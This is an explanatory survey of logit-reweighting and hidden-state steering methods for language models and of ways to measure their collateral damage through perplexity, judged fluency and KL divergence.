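# Measuring collateral damage from logit reweighting and hidden-state steering

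## What are logit reweighting and hidden-state steering, and what counts as collateral damage?

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers mostly shape its output through training or prompting, but they can also intervene while it runs. Two families of methods do this without changing the model's weights. Logit reweighting changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Hidden-state steering, also called activation steering, changes the internal vectors from which the model computes those scores. People have used both to make text more polite, less toxic or more cheerful.

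Either kind of control can also cause unwanted changes, called collateral damage. For example, a model pushed towards a cheerful tone may start repeating itself, or get a date wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Measuring collateral damage requires being clear about where in the computation the control acts and what its users wanted from it.

### One step of generation

Suppose the context, meaning the text so far, is "The nurse will". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, each vector has 1,600 numbers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward network works on each position separately, and the layer adds its results to the incoming vector. Researchers, including Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) in *Steering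 Language Models with Activation Engineering*, call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token position is a hidden state, written $h$.

After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding matrix, $W$, turns the final hidden state at the last position into one logit for every token in the vocabulary: $z = W h$. (Most models rescale the vector just before this.) A logit is a raw score and can be negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

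$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)}}$$

A sampler then draws a token from these probabilities, say "give". The context becomes "The nurse will give", and the process repeats. A control that changes one token therefore changes the input to every later step.

Hidden-state steering changes the hidden state $h$ at some layer of the model, while logit reweighting changes the logits $z$, or the probabilities, after the final layer has run and before the next token is sampled.

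### Logit reweighting

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes the general form as

$$z' = z + \lambda s,$$

where $s$ gives each token a score and $\lambda$ is the control strength. In probabilities this reads $p'(v) \propto p(v)\,e^{\lambda s(v)}$, which statisticians know as exponential tilting.

Suppose only three tokens can follow "The nurse will": "administer" with a logit of 2, "give" with 1 and "banana" with −3. Softmax gives them probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.5%. A control for plain language adds 1.5 to the logit of "give", which changes the probabilities to 38%, 62% and 0.25%. The odds of "give" against "administer" rise by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5. The probability of "banana" halves even though its logit didn't change, because the probabilities have to sum to one.

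Camargo shows that the formula can reach any target distribution $Q$ exactly by setting $s = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log(Q/p)$, as long as $Q$ gives probability only to tokens that have nonzero probability under the model. A method's effects on the text, good and bad, therefore depend on how it chooses $s$.

Logit reweighting takes the least computation when the token scores come from a table computed once, in advance. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) count how often each token occurs in elementary-level texts, for example, and in texts at other levels. They take the log-odds and divide by an estimated standard error so that rare words do not get extreme scores. At each step, their method, SWAI, picks the few tokens with the highest table scores from the model's most probable candidates and adds the same constant to the logit of each. A token has the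 same score in every context, so "give" scores the same in a sentence about medicine as in one about traffic.

A classifier can read the context. The one in *FUDGE*, by Yang and Klein (2021), takes an unfinished text and predicts whether the finished text will have the wanted attribute, for example formality. They train it by cutting labelled texts off at every possible point and keeping the label of the whole. Multiplying its output by the model's own probability gives, by Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token given the attribute:

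$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{\le i})\,P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Because the classifier predicts whether the finished text will meet the requirement, it can favour a token that only helps later. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable, the method first produced "pretty" so that "clear" could follow as the tenth syllable.

An ordinary classifier takes a lot of compute because it has to read every candidate continuation separately. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a small class-conditional language model, trained on texts that each begin with a code for their class. The model runs twice on the same context, once with the wanted code and once with its opposite. The two runs give the probability of every possible next token under each class, and Bayes' rule then gives the class probability for the whole vocabulary at once. Comparing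 the two runs also cancels out preferences that appear under both codes, such as the preference for "cinematic" in a model trained on film reviews.

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), applied to toxicity and sentiment, uses an expert model fine-tuned on desirable text and an anti-expert fine-tuned on undesirable text. Each produces logits for the current context, and the method adds the difference, expert minus anti-expert, to the base model's logits. Both can be much smaller than the base model. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) uses only the base model. It runs that model on the raw prompt and on the prompt with an extra prefix, and uses the difference in log-probabilities as the score. A strength of 1 reproduces ordinary prompting with the prefix, larger values exaggerate the prefix's effect, and negative values push away from it, so a prefix that describes the text as toxic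 can reduce toxicity.

The last common source is a reward model, which learns to rate responses from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) appends each candidate token to the context, has the reward model rate the result, and adds the weighted rating to the language model's own score for the token. The reward model was trained on whole responses, but ARGS uses it to rate partial ones. FUDGE avoids this mismatch by training on partial text.

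| Method | Score $s$ for a candidate token $v$ | Name of the strength | Tokens it considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAI (An and colleagues) | 1 for the candidates with the highest table scores, 0 for the rest | $\delta$ | the model's top $K$ |
| FUDGE (Yang and Klein) | log-probability that the finished text has the attribute | fixed at 1 | the model's top 200 |
| GeDi (Krause and colleagues) | log-probability of the wanted class | $\omega > 1$ | all, minus many with a low class probability |
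| DExperts (Liu and colleagues) | expert logit minus anti-expert logit | $\alpha$ | the base model's top $k$ or top $p$ |
| PREADD (Pei and colleagues) | log-probability with the prefix minus log-probability without it | $\alpha$, may be negative | all |
| ARGS (Khanov and colleagues) | reward for the context plus $v$ | $w$ | the model's top $k$ |

As the last column shows, most of the methods restrict the change to tokens that already have a fair probability under the model. One reason is to save computation, since ARGS calculates a reward for each candidate. The other is that scores are least reliable where the model's probabilities are tiny. Suppose an expert gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a million and an anti-expert gives it one in a billion. Both probabilities are negligible, but the log of their ratio is 6.9, compared with 0.18 for a sensible word with a probability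 of 60% under the expert and 50% under the anti-expert. At a strength of 2, which Liu and colleagues used against toxicity, the factor for the nonsense token is a million.

They prevent this by removing tokens that are improbable under the base model before adding the difference. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which favours tokens to which a strong model gives a higher probability than a weak one does, applies a similar cut-off based on the strong model's probabilities. Pei and colleagues sample from the whole vocabulary, and report that strengths beyond about 2.5 in either direction tend to produce degenerate text as the logits of nonsensical tokens rise.

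Yang and Klein say the limit of 200 candidates is one reason their method cannot guarantee the attribute. Dropping improbable tokens also changes the text even when the control strength is zero, so a comparison that drops them only for the controlled model mixes the effect of dropping tokens with the effect of control.

### Hidden-state steering

The basic operation in the second family looks much the same:

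$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction in the space of hidden states and $\alpha$ is the control strength. The layers above compute with $h'$ instead of $h$, and later token positions also use $h'$ through attention. Steering reduces to a simple change in the logits only when it is applied after the last layer.

The usual way to find $v$ is to take texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not, record the hidden states at one layer, and subtract the means:

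$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The subtraction should cancel what the two sets have in common and leave the behaviour. How well it isolates the behaviour depends on how closely the texts match in everything else. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) groups several well-known methods under this subtraction. In activation addition, Turner and colleagues run the model on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one prompt's hidden states from the other's at a chosen layer. They multiply the difference by an injection coefficient and add it to the residual stream at that layer, at a chosen position in the user's prompt.

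Contrastive activation addition uses hundreds of pairs instead of one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) take multiple-choice questions and complete each one twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. They record the hidden states at that letter, which is the only difference between the two versions. They then average the differences between the paired hidden states over the dataset to reduce noise, and add the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt.

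Methods also differ in which layer they steer. Panickssery and colleagues try every layer and keep the one with the largest effect, which is about the thirteenth in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. According to *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026), a bad choice of layer can leave the model worse off than no steering. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) steers at every layer, partly because later layers can compensate for a change made earlier. Some methods change only parts of a layer, such as *IDEEA* (2026), which changes selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step.

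Steering methods differ just as much in which token positions they change. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), many methods steer one position, such as the last token of the input, or apply the same strength at every position they steer, while newer ones set a separate strength for each token. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steer every position, including the prompt, whereas contrastive activation addition does not steer the prompt.

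Steering methods also differ in whether the push adapts to the input. A constant $\alpha v$ that promotes refusal pushes equally hard whether the model was about to refuse a request or comply with it. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation of contrastive activation addition, because the strength setting alone then does not determine how the steered model behaves. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes a method, CAST, that steers only when the hidden state is similar enough to a stored pattern. The contextual gates mentioned above compute the strength from the current hidden state, and *IDEEA* selects the direction based on the input. Adapting to the input may matter more for collateral damage than the choice of layer, since a control that stays off for unrelated prompts does not change the answers to them.

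Values of $\alpha$ are hard to compare across papers because papers scale their steering vectors differently. Ong and colleagues scale every direction to unit length and multiply it by a factor that evens out differences between layers, whereas Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference of means by $\alpha$. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the choice of $\alpha$ as largely heuristic even within a single method.

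The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), an early method that Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), doesn't fit neatly into either family. It uses a small attribute model, such as a sentiment classifier, to assess where the text is heading. It then follows the classifier's gradient to shift the keys and values, the vectors that each attention layer stores for past tokens and reads again at later steps. It usually makes three to ten such updates per token, then runs the model forward again from the shifted states to get new logits. This is hidden-state steering, but with a direction computed at each step instead of a stored one. Camargo groups PPLM with GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE as steering during decoding, while Turner and colleagues describe it as a precursor of activation engineering.

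The confusion has some basis because PPLM uses both hidden-state steering and logit reweighting. It first changes hidden states to obtain a new distribution $\tilde p$. To keep the text fluent, Dathathri and colleagues then mix $\tilde p$ with the unmodified distribution $p$, sampling in proportion to $\tilde p^{\gamma} p^{1-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0.8 and 0.95. In logits this is $z + \gamma(\tilde z - z)$, the general form of logit reweighting with $\tilde z - z$ as the score. Damage in PPLM's output could therefore come from either stage.

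### Target effect and collateral damage

Suppose a publisher wants a model's science answers in language that a ten-year-old can read. When asked why pasta cooks slowly in the mountains, the unsteered model says that reduced atmospheric pressure at altitude lowers the boiling point of water. With a control for simple language switched on, the model might say that the air presses down less high up, so water boils before it gets as hot. It might instead say that it is cold high up, so water has to get hotter before it boils. The second simple answer is wrong, but both use short words and would get similar scores from a readability formula.

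The easier wording is the target effect, the change that the control is meant to produce. The false physics is collateral damage, an unwanted change beyond the target effect. Collateral damage is measured against the unsteered model, which is the same model run with the same prompts and sampling settings but with the control off. If the unsteered model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and the controlled model gets 26 wrong, the control accounts for only six of the 26 errors.

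Whether a change counts as collateral damage depends on the stated goal. The publisher asked for shorter words, so they aren't damage, even though a measure of vocabulary would count them as a loss. The lost fact is damage because nobody asked for it to be removed. Both simpler answers also omit the phrase "atmospheric pressure", which is fine for a ten-year-old but is damage for a student whose exam tests the term, although the control and the text are the same. A researcher who hasn't written down the goal beforehand can classify almost any change as either intended or damage. Yang and Klein's translation example has a two-part goal. The English should be formal and should keep the meaning of the Spanish original, since formal English is pointless if that meaning is lost.

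Logit reweighting and hidden-state steering can damage a model's fluency, variety, knowledge, reasoning, confidence in its answers, or other behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. Ong and colleagues call steering's effect on the targeted behaviour the self-effect, and its effects on all other behaviours cross-effects. They count every cross-effect as a side effect, which is useful for listing them but does not settle which are harmful. They mention that steering a model to be concise can make it seem less expert, which would matter to a legal adviser but not to someone who wants a bus timetable.

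*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines collateral damage more narrowly, in terms of the model's hidden state. If $h$ is the hidden state before steering, $x$ is the hidden state after it, and $f$ is a direction that stands for some feature other than the target, the damage is the expected value of $(f^\top(x-h))^2$ over all such features. Features can carry different weights, because what deserves protection can vary with the task or the user, so this definition also depends on the stated goal. It is unsuitable for comparing the two families, because logit reweighting doesn't change the hidden state at the step where it acts. There $x = h$, so the damage is zero even if the next word is irrelevant. The behavioural definition applies to both families because it is based on the model's output text and probabilities.

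## What does perplexity reveal about a controlled model?

Researchers who check a controlled model for collateral damage usually begin with fluency, and their usual measure of it is perplexity, a number for how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

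Suppose a model gives the three tokens of "water boils sooner" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The negative logs are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and their average is 1.46, so the perplexity is $e^{1.46}$, or about 4.3. A model that spread its probability evenly over 4.3 tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. If a control cuts the last probability to 0.001 and leaves the other two unchanged, the perplexity rises to 20, so one very improbable token can dominate the perplexity of a short text.

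The formula needs a text and a model that supplies the probabilities. Papers choose these in three ways and call all three results perplexity.

| Text | Model that supplies the probabilities | What raises the perplexity | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed, usually written by people | the controlled model | lower probabilities for the words that really come next | loops and drift that build up once the model reads its own output |
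| written by the controlled model | a separate scoring model | garbled text, but also rare words and unusual ideas | repetition and stock phrases |
| written by the controlled model | the unsteered model | anything the unsteered model would rarely write, wanted or unwanted | repetition and stock phrases |

None of the three reliably detects a false statement written in ordinary words. A scoring model may well assign low perplexity to the false claim that water has to get hotter before it boils in the mountains. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) notes that a sentence can be fluent and still have the wrong meaning.

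### Predicting a fixed text

To measure fixed-text perplexity, a researcher feeds the controlled model an existing text one token at a time and records the probability it assigns to each actual next token. This is called teacher forcing, because the model never continues from its own samples. The measurement takes little compute, has no sampling noise, and works for both logit reweighting and hidden-state steering.

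For logit reweighting the change has an exact form. With token scores $s$ and control strength $\lambda$, the log-probability of the actual next token $x$ changes by

$$\lambda s(x) - \log \sum_v p(v)\,e^{\lambda s(v)}.$$

The sum is large wherever the control promotes tokens that were already fairly likely. In the earlier example, a bias of 1.5 on "give" raises the log-probability of "give" by 0.84 and lowers that of "administer" by 0.66. Text that uses "administer" often therefore gets a higher perplexity. On text that the unsteered model wrote, the average loss in log-probability estimates the KL divergence, which measures how far the controlled distribution has moved.

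Some methods need adjusting before a researcher can measure their perplexity on a fixed text. FUDGE considers only 200 candidates for each next word, so a single word outside that set would get a probability of zero and make the perplexity infinite. Removing the limit gives a finite number, but the method being tested then differs slightly from the one that writes the text. Contrastive activation addition is also hard to test this way because it steers only after the user's prompt, and a Wikipedia article has no prompt.

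Turner and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on GPT-2-XL, using a wedding vector made from the prompt "weddings" and a blank prompt. They took 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, and split them into sentences. Half of the documents contained a word such as "bride" or "honeymoon". Adding the vector at layer 16 multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on wedding-related sentences and by 0.994 on the others. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead of steering gave ratios of 0.890 and 1.132, which is about the same effect on wedding-related sentences but a clear loss on unrelated ones.

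Perplexity measured the target effect on one set of sentences and collateral damage on the other. A single average over both sets would have mixed the two effects.

The test was mild, though. It used an injection coefficient of 1, while other demonstrations in the same paper use 10 or 15. Turner and colleagues also excluded predictions at the positions where they had added the vector, so any damage there did not count. A breakdown by token shows changes that the averages hide. "Bride" became about five times as likely, as intended, but "OG" and "08" also roughly doubled in probability. Those two tokens are so rare that this hardly affects perplexity. The steered model also became worse at predicting runs of null characters, for unexplained reasons. The researchers had removed such runs from the corpus beforehand, and perplexity on a fixed corpus can only detect damage on the kinds of text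 it includes.

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) drew early trade-off curves, which plot collateral damage against target effect as control strength varies. They found neurons whose activity distinguishes toxic sentences from harmless ones and reduced that activity. They measured the target effect with a classifier that rated the toxicity of the model's continuations, and the damage with perplexity on a fixed set of Wikipedia text.

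The paper that introduced AURA compared several ways of reducing neuron activity in MPT-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Setting a small number of neurons to zero reduced toxicity slightly, but beyond about 2,000 neurons both perplexity and toxicity rose. Halving the neurons' activity worked better, cutting toxicity by a factor of 2.3 while raising perplexity by 0.92 from a starting value of 5.98. AURA, which scales each neuron down according to how well it detects toxicity, cut toxicity by a factor of 1.8, raised perplexity by 0.34 and needed no tuning. As a check, the paper also tested damping randomly chosen neurons, which raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged.

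DExperts, a logit-reweighting method, reduced GPT-2-XL's toxicity by a factor of 1.2 and raised its Wikipedia perplexity from 29.07 to 30.55. AURA, which steers hidden states, reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.3 and lowered perplexity to 28.11. This compares the two families directly, but only on one old model and with one reported setting for each method.

Their results also show that Wikipedia perplexity can miss damage to task performance. On Llama 2, zeroing neurons raised perplexity from 5.98 to 7.92, and AURA raised it to 7.96. Yet zeroing lowered the average score on five question-answering and common-sense tasks by about four points, while AURA left it almost unchanged.

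A rise in perplexity can be the goal, since a detoxified model should assign low probability to toxic comments. AURA raised the model's perplexity on such comments by a median of 193 points. Suau and colleagues report this as a success and count only the rise on Wikipedia as damage.

Perplexity on fixed text is most useful when a control breaks the model outright. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steered a model away from fabrication at every token in layers 19 to 32 and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. With a vector derived from the tokens of the model's responses, perplexity was 7.6 at a steering magnitude of 0.5, 44 at 1 and 401 at 1.5. With a vector from the last token of the prompt, which steered more effectively, it was 5.5, 8.1 and 14.6 at the same magnitudes. Random vectors left perplexity near its baseline, which suggests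 that the increase depended on the vector's direction and not only its size.

A good perplexity on fixed text is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because under teacher forcing every prediction starts from a context that a person wrote. In use, the model reads its own output, so a small bias towards one word can put that word into the context, which makes it more likely again. Turner and colleagues also scored generated text, where activation addition looked far less harmless. They steered OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Measured with OpenAI's davinci-002, the continuations had a perplexity of 24.2 when steering turned positive reviews negative, compared with 8.95 without steering. The model, vector and task all differed from those in the wedding test, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of scoring generated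 text instead of fixed text.

### Scoring what the model writes

Part of that rise from 8.95 to 24.2 is hard to call damage. A review that praises a film and then turns against it is harder to predict than one that stays positive, even when both are well written. Turner and colleagues describe some of the increase as unavoidable in the task. Perplexity measured on generated text always has this problem, because the control changes the text and the score doesn't separate the changes the user asked for from damage. Different scoring models also give different values for the same text, and the sampling settings can change the result even with the control off.

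The problem is worse when the unsteered model does the scoring. This method needs no second model, but it measures how far the text departs from what the model would have written without control, and any successful control causes some departure. If a model that normally writes for adults is made to answer a ten-year-old, its answer will tend to score worse because it is simple.

An unsteered model often gives its own text a higher (worse) perplexity than it gives some steered text. In *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, Ahmed (2026) added scores based on word sequences in *Don Quixote* to the logits of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Perplexity under the unsteered model was 43.4 for unsteered text and 21.1 for text generated at a control strength of 0.1. At a strength of 0.8, perplexity passed 1,500 and the text was nonsense. Ahmed treats the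 early fall as a gain in fluency, but the experiment used only 20 prompts and had no human or model judge to confirm that the text read better.

Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, found a similar fall with hidden-state steering but interprets it differently. The paper compares watermarking text by steering hidden states with watermarking it by adding a bias to the logits of a pseudo-random set of tokens. When Pletenev steered Qwen3-1.7B towards formal or complex language at moderate strength, perplexity under the unsteered model fell to between 0.72 and 0.90 times its baseline. He attributes this to more generic phrasing. Without the control, sampling sometimes draws an unlikely word, so a control that pushes the model towards stock phrases can make text more predictable than the model's normal output.

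Human-written text shows the same pattern. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used the small version of GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of personal narratives before and after three AI systems rewrote them. The human originals averaged 22.8 and the rewrites between 17.7 and 21.8. The lower scores show only that the rewrites are more typical, not that they are better.

Pletenev uses the absolute value of the log of the perplexity ratio, so that a fall to 0.72 counts as much as a rise to 1.39. This catches the slide into generic phrasing, but it can miss damage when two kinds of failure cancel out. With stronger steering towards formality, about one completion in ten on Qwen3 had collapsed into a loop, yet the perplexity ratio was only 1.15. An independent scoring model confirmed the effect. Pletenev therefore also discards any setting where more than 5% of completions are empty or have fewer than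 half of their four-word sequences unique.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared perplexity under the unsteered model with a judge's ratings of coherency. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, such as "evil" and "humorous", and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the coherency of the responses from 0 to 100. Coherency fell much faster when they steered towards a persona than away from it. On Qwen, perplexity rose by a similar amount in both directions. On Llama, it rose more steeply towards the persona, roughly in line with the judge's ratings. A researcher without those ratings would not have known that perplexity reflected the difference in coherency only on Llama.

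### Perplexity against judged fluency

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested the link between perplexity and fluency on a larger scale. They used four models (Qwen3 in three sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3), each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow requests). The main task was to make a model write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, from a generic prompt like "Describe a place", and a second was to reduce toxicity.

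The study compared five kinds of control. One was a prompt that told the model it specialised in a concept, and another was light fine-tuning on 400 sentences about that concept. The other three were steering methods: contrastive activation addition; ITI, which takes its direction from a classifier; and Linear AcT, which fits a linear map from ordinary hidden states to those for text about the concept. The study did not test logit reweighting. It generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for every combination of model, method and concept.

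A separate model, OLMo2-13B, computed the perplexities. The larger OLMo2-32B served as the judge, scoring each continuation 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for presence of the concept and for following the instruction. To check the judge, the researchers rated 1,200 continuations themselves without knowing which method had produced them. Their fluency scores matched the judge's in about 85% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 for fluency. That is respectable but below the average of 0.82 among the human raters on a small shared set. For following instructions, kappa between the judge and the researchers was only 0.46.

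On base models, steering that introduced the concept also made the text much less fluent, often because the model kept repeating the concept's name. Contrastive activation addition had the best balance of the three methods. Prompting and fine-tuning introduced the concept more reliably and with better fluency, but were worse than steering at removing toxicity. On instruction-tuned models, concept steering barely worked. The text scored close to the maximum of 2 for fluency but was mostly indistinguishable from unsteered text. A fluency score from such a model therefore can't show that a method does little collateral damage unless the target effect is reported beside it.

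Macocco and colleagues then averaged each measure for each of the 48 pairings of model and method, and compared the rankings. The Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with judged fluency was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

Their examples show that both low and high perplexity can be misleading about the quality of a text. Of the five continuations they list, the one with the lowest perplexity, 4.29, only repeated that carrots are carrots. The one with the highest, 50.31, was "What is the sound of the carrot?", which is a perfectly good sentence.

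The loop has low perplexity because the scoring model has the earlier copies in its context and can predict the next one. Suppose a 100-token text starts with ten tokens that each have a probability of 0.05, then repeats them nine times with a probability of 0.95 per token. Its perplexity is about 1.4, lower than that of almost any sensible text. Repetition doesn't always lower perplexity, though. Ahmed's high-strength text also repeated itself, but its perplexities were in the thousands.

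The odd question has high perplexity because it is short and contains an unlikely word. If "carrot" has a probability of one in 100,000 in an eight-token sentence, it multiplies the perplexity by about 4.2. In a 100-token text, the same word would multiply it by 1.12. Fine-tuned models in the study tended to write ornate prose with unusual word choices, so its perplexity was high even though the judge rated it fluent.

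Perplexity can carry information even when the correlation is zero. Loops and plain good prose both produced low values, while nonsense and original writing both produced high ones. The relation could therefore cancel out across such different methods and still hold for one method as its strength increases. Macocco and colleagues suggest that perplexity may be better for comparing models than for judging single texts. If they mean comparing averages over generated text, their own result counts against this, since each of the 48 values already averages many thousands of continuations.

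The type-token ratio should also be read with some caution. It did well here because the typical failure was a loop, and the ratio measures repetition. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would be sensitive enough for methods that do subtler harm. Shuffling the words of a good paragraph, for example, would leave its ratio unchanged. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) uses a score that squares the share of distinct word pairs and divides by the log of perplexity. Loops score low because they repeat word pairs. Gibberish scores low because its perplexity is high, but high perplexity also lowers the score of good prose that is unusual.

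### How far to trust the judge

All of this treats a language model's fluency ratings as the standard. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models used as judges often confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. This matters because controlled text may depart from the prompt on purpose. If the prompt asks for a place and the controlled model writes about carrots, a judge that lowers the fluency score for irrelevance would record the target effect as a loss of fluency. Macocco and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the judge to ignore relevance and by having each criterion rated separately.

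Izawa and colleagues used a deliberately broad coherency score, which covers clarity, lack of confusion and the absence of hallucinations (invented facts). One of their six personas was a model that makes things up. Successful steering towards that persona has to lower the coherency score, but there is no reason for it to worsen perplexity. Some of the disagreement between the two measures may come from this rather than from any failure of perplexity to detect bad prose.

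LLM judges also do worse on some kinds of text. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that they perform poorly when assessing redundancy, coherence and grammar in summaries of clinical documents. Steering often produces redundant text, although one word repeated for 100 tokens is easier to spot than a point made twice in a summary. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that judges are generally less effective than human annotators at interpreting fluency, so agreement with people on English text may not carry over to other languages.

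LLM judges may share some of perplexity's bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that they favour text they wrote themselves, and that this preference is linked to how familiar the text is. A judge that prefers familiar text would reward a control that pushes a model towards stock phrases, just as perplexity does. In the carrot experiments, this bias can't have been strong enough to make the two measures agree, but it could still matter when neither method produces loops and one writes more blandly than the other. The most direct way to find out is to have people rate a random sample from each method without knowing which method produced it.

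## How far did the output distribution move, and how far did it need to?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares a model's next-token probabilities with and without the control. Unlike perplexity and fluency ratings, which assess text, it needs no scoring model or judge. It works for both logit reweighting and hidden-state steering because both produce a distribution over the same tokens. It counts wanted and unwanted changes together, but for simple controls, a short calculation gives the smallest divergence that could have produced the target effect. A researcher can then attribute any divergence above that minimum to the method.

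### Two directions

Let $p$ be the unsteered model's distribution over the next token and $q$ the controlled model's. There are two ways to measure the divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Both values are zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but they usually differ from each other. $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ averages over the tokens the controlled model would write, so it is large when the control promotes previously very improbable tokens. $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ averages over the tokens the unsteered model would write, so it is large when the control suppresses previously common tokens. If a control raises one token from one in a million to 10% and scales the others down by the same factor, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$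 is 1.06 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is 0.11. The reverse change, from 10% to one in a million, swaps the two values.

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when a method removes tokens altogether. If $q(v)$ is zero for a token that the unsteered model might have written, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is infinite, for the same reason that fixed-text perplexity can be. $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ stays finite. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives its value as $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the total probability that the unsteered model gives to the remaining tokens. The divergence is 0.05 nats when those tokens hold 95% of the probability and 4.6 nats when they hold 1%.

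Most of the logit-reweighting methods described earlier have an infinite $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ because they cut off some tokens, whereas hidden-state steering leaves every token with some probability. Comparing the two families by $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ therefore requires leaving out the cut-offs. Applying a top-$k$ cut-off to both distributions doesn't solve the problem, because each may keep tokens that the other drops, and then the KL divergence is infinite in both directions.

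### From one token to a whole text

The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities for a text is a sum with one term per token. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions over whole texts without and with the control. Averaging the sum over texts from $Q$ gives the chain rule, which Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, write as

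$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)\big].$$

The contexts $y_{<t}$ come from the controlled model for $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ and from the unsteered model for $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose a control that promotes carrots causes a divergence of 0.01 nats per token in ordinary contexts and 2 nats once the text has mentioned carrots. If half of the contexts in the controlled model's text mention carrots, the average is about 1 nat per token. If 1% of the contexts in the unsteered model's text do, the same quantity averages about 0.03 nats. Teacher forcing on Wikipedia would give a third value, which is not the divergence between the two models' texts in either direction.

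A researcher can estimate $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ by sampling responses from the controlled model, computing their log-probabilities under both models and averaging the difference. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure for whole responses and concentrates on values below 10 nats, because earlier work found that models beyond that point overfit the reward. A per-token value looks much smaller, but 0.1 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 200-token response.

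An average over tokens can also hide where the change happens. *Steering Externalities* (2026) plots the divergence at each token for Gemma-7B-it, an instruction-tuned Google model, when it is steered towards either compliance or output in JSON, a structured data format. In both cases the divergence peaks in the first few tokens and then settles. Those tokens often determine whether the model refuses, so a change there can alter the whole response while adding little to the average if the response is long.

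### The smallest change that reaches a target

Suppose each token has a score $s(v)$, such as 1 for a simple word and 0 for any other, and the goal is an average score of at least $m$. Many distributions meet that goal. The one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is the exponential tilt

$$q(v)=\frac{p(v)\,e^{\lambda s(v)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_u p(u)\,e^{\lambda s(u)},$$

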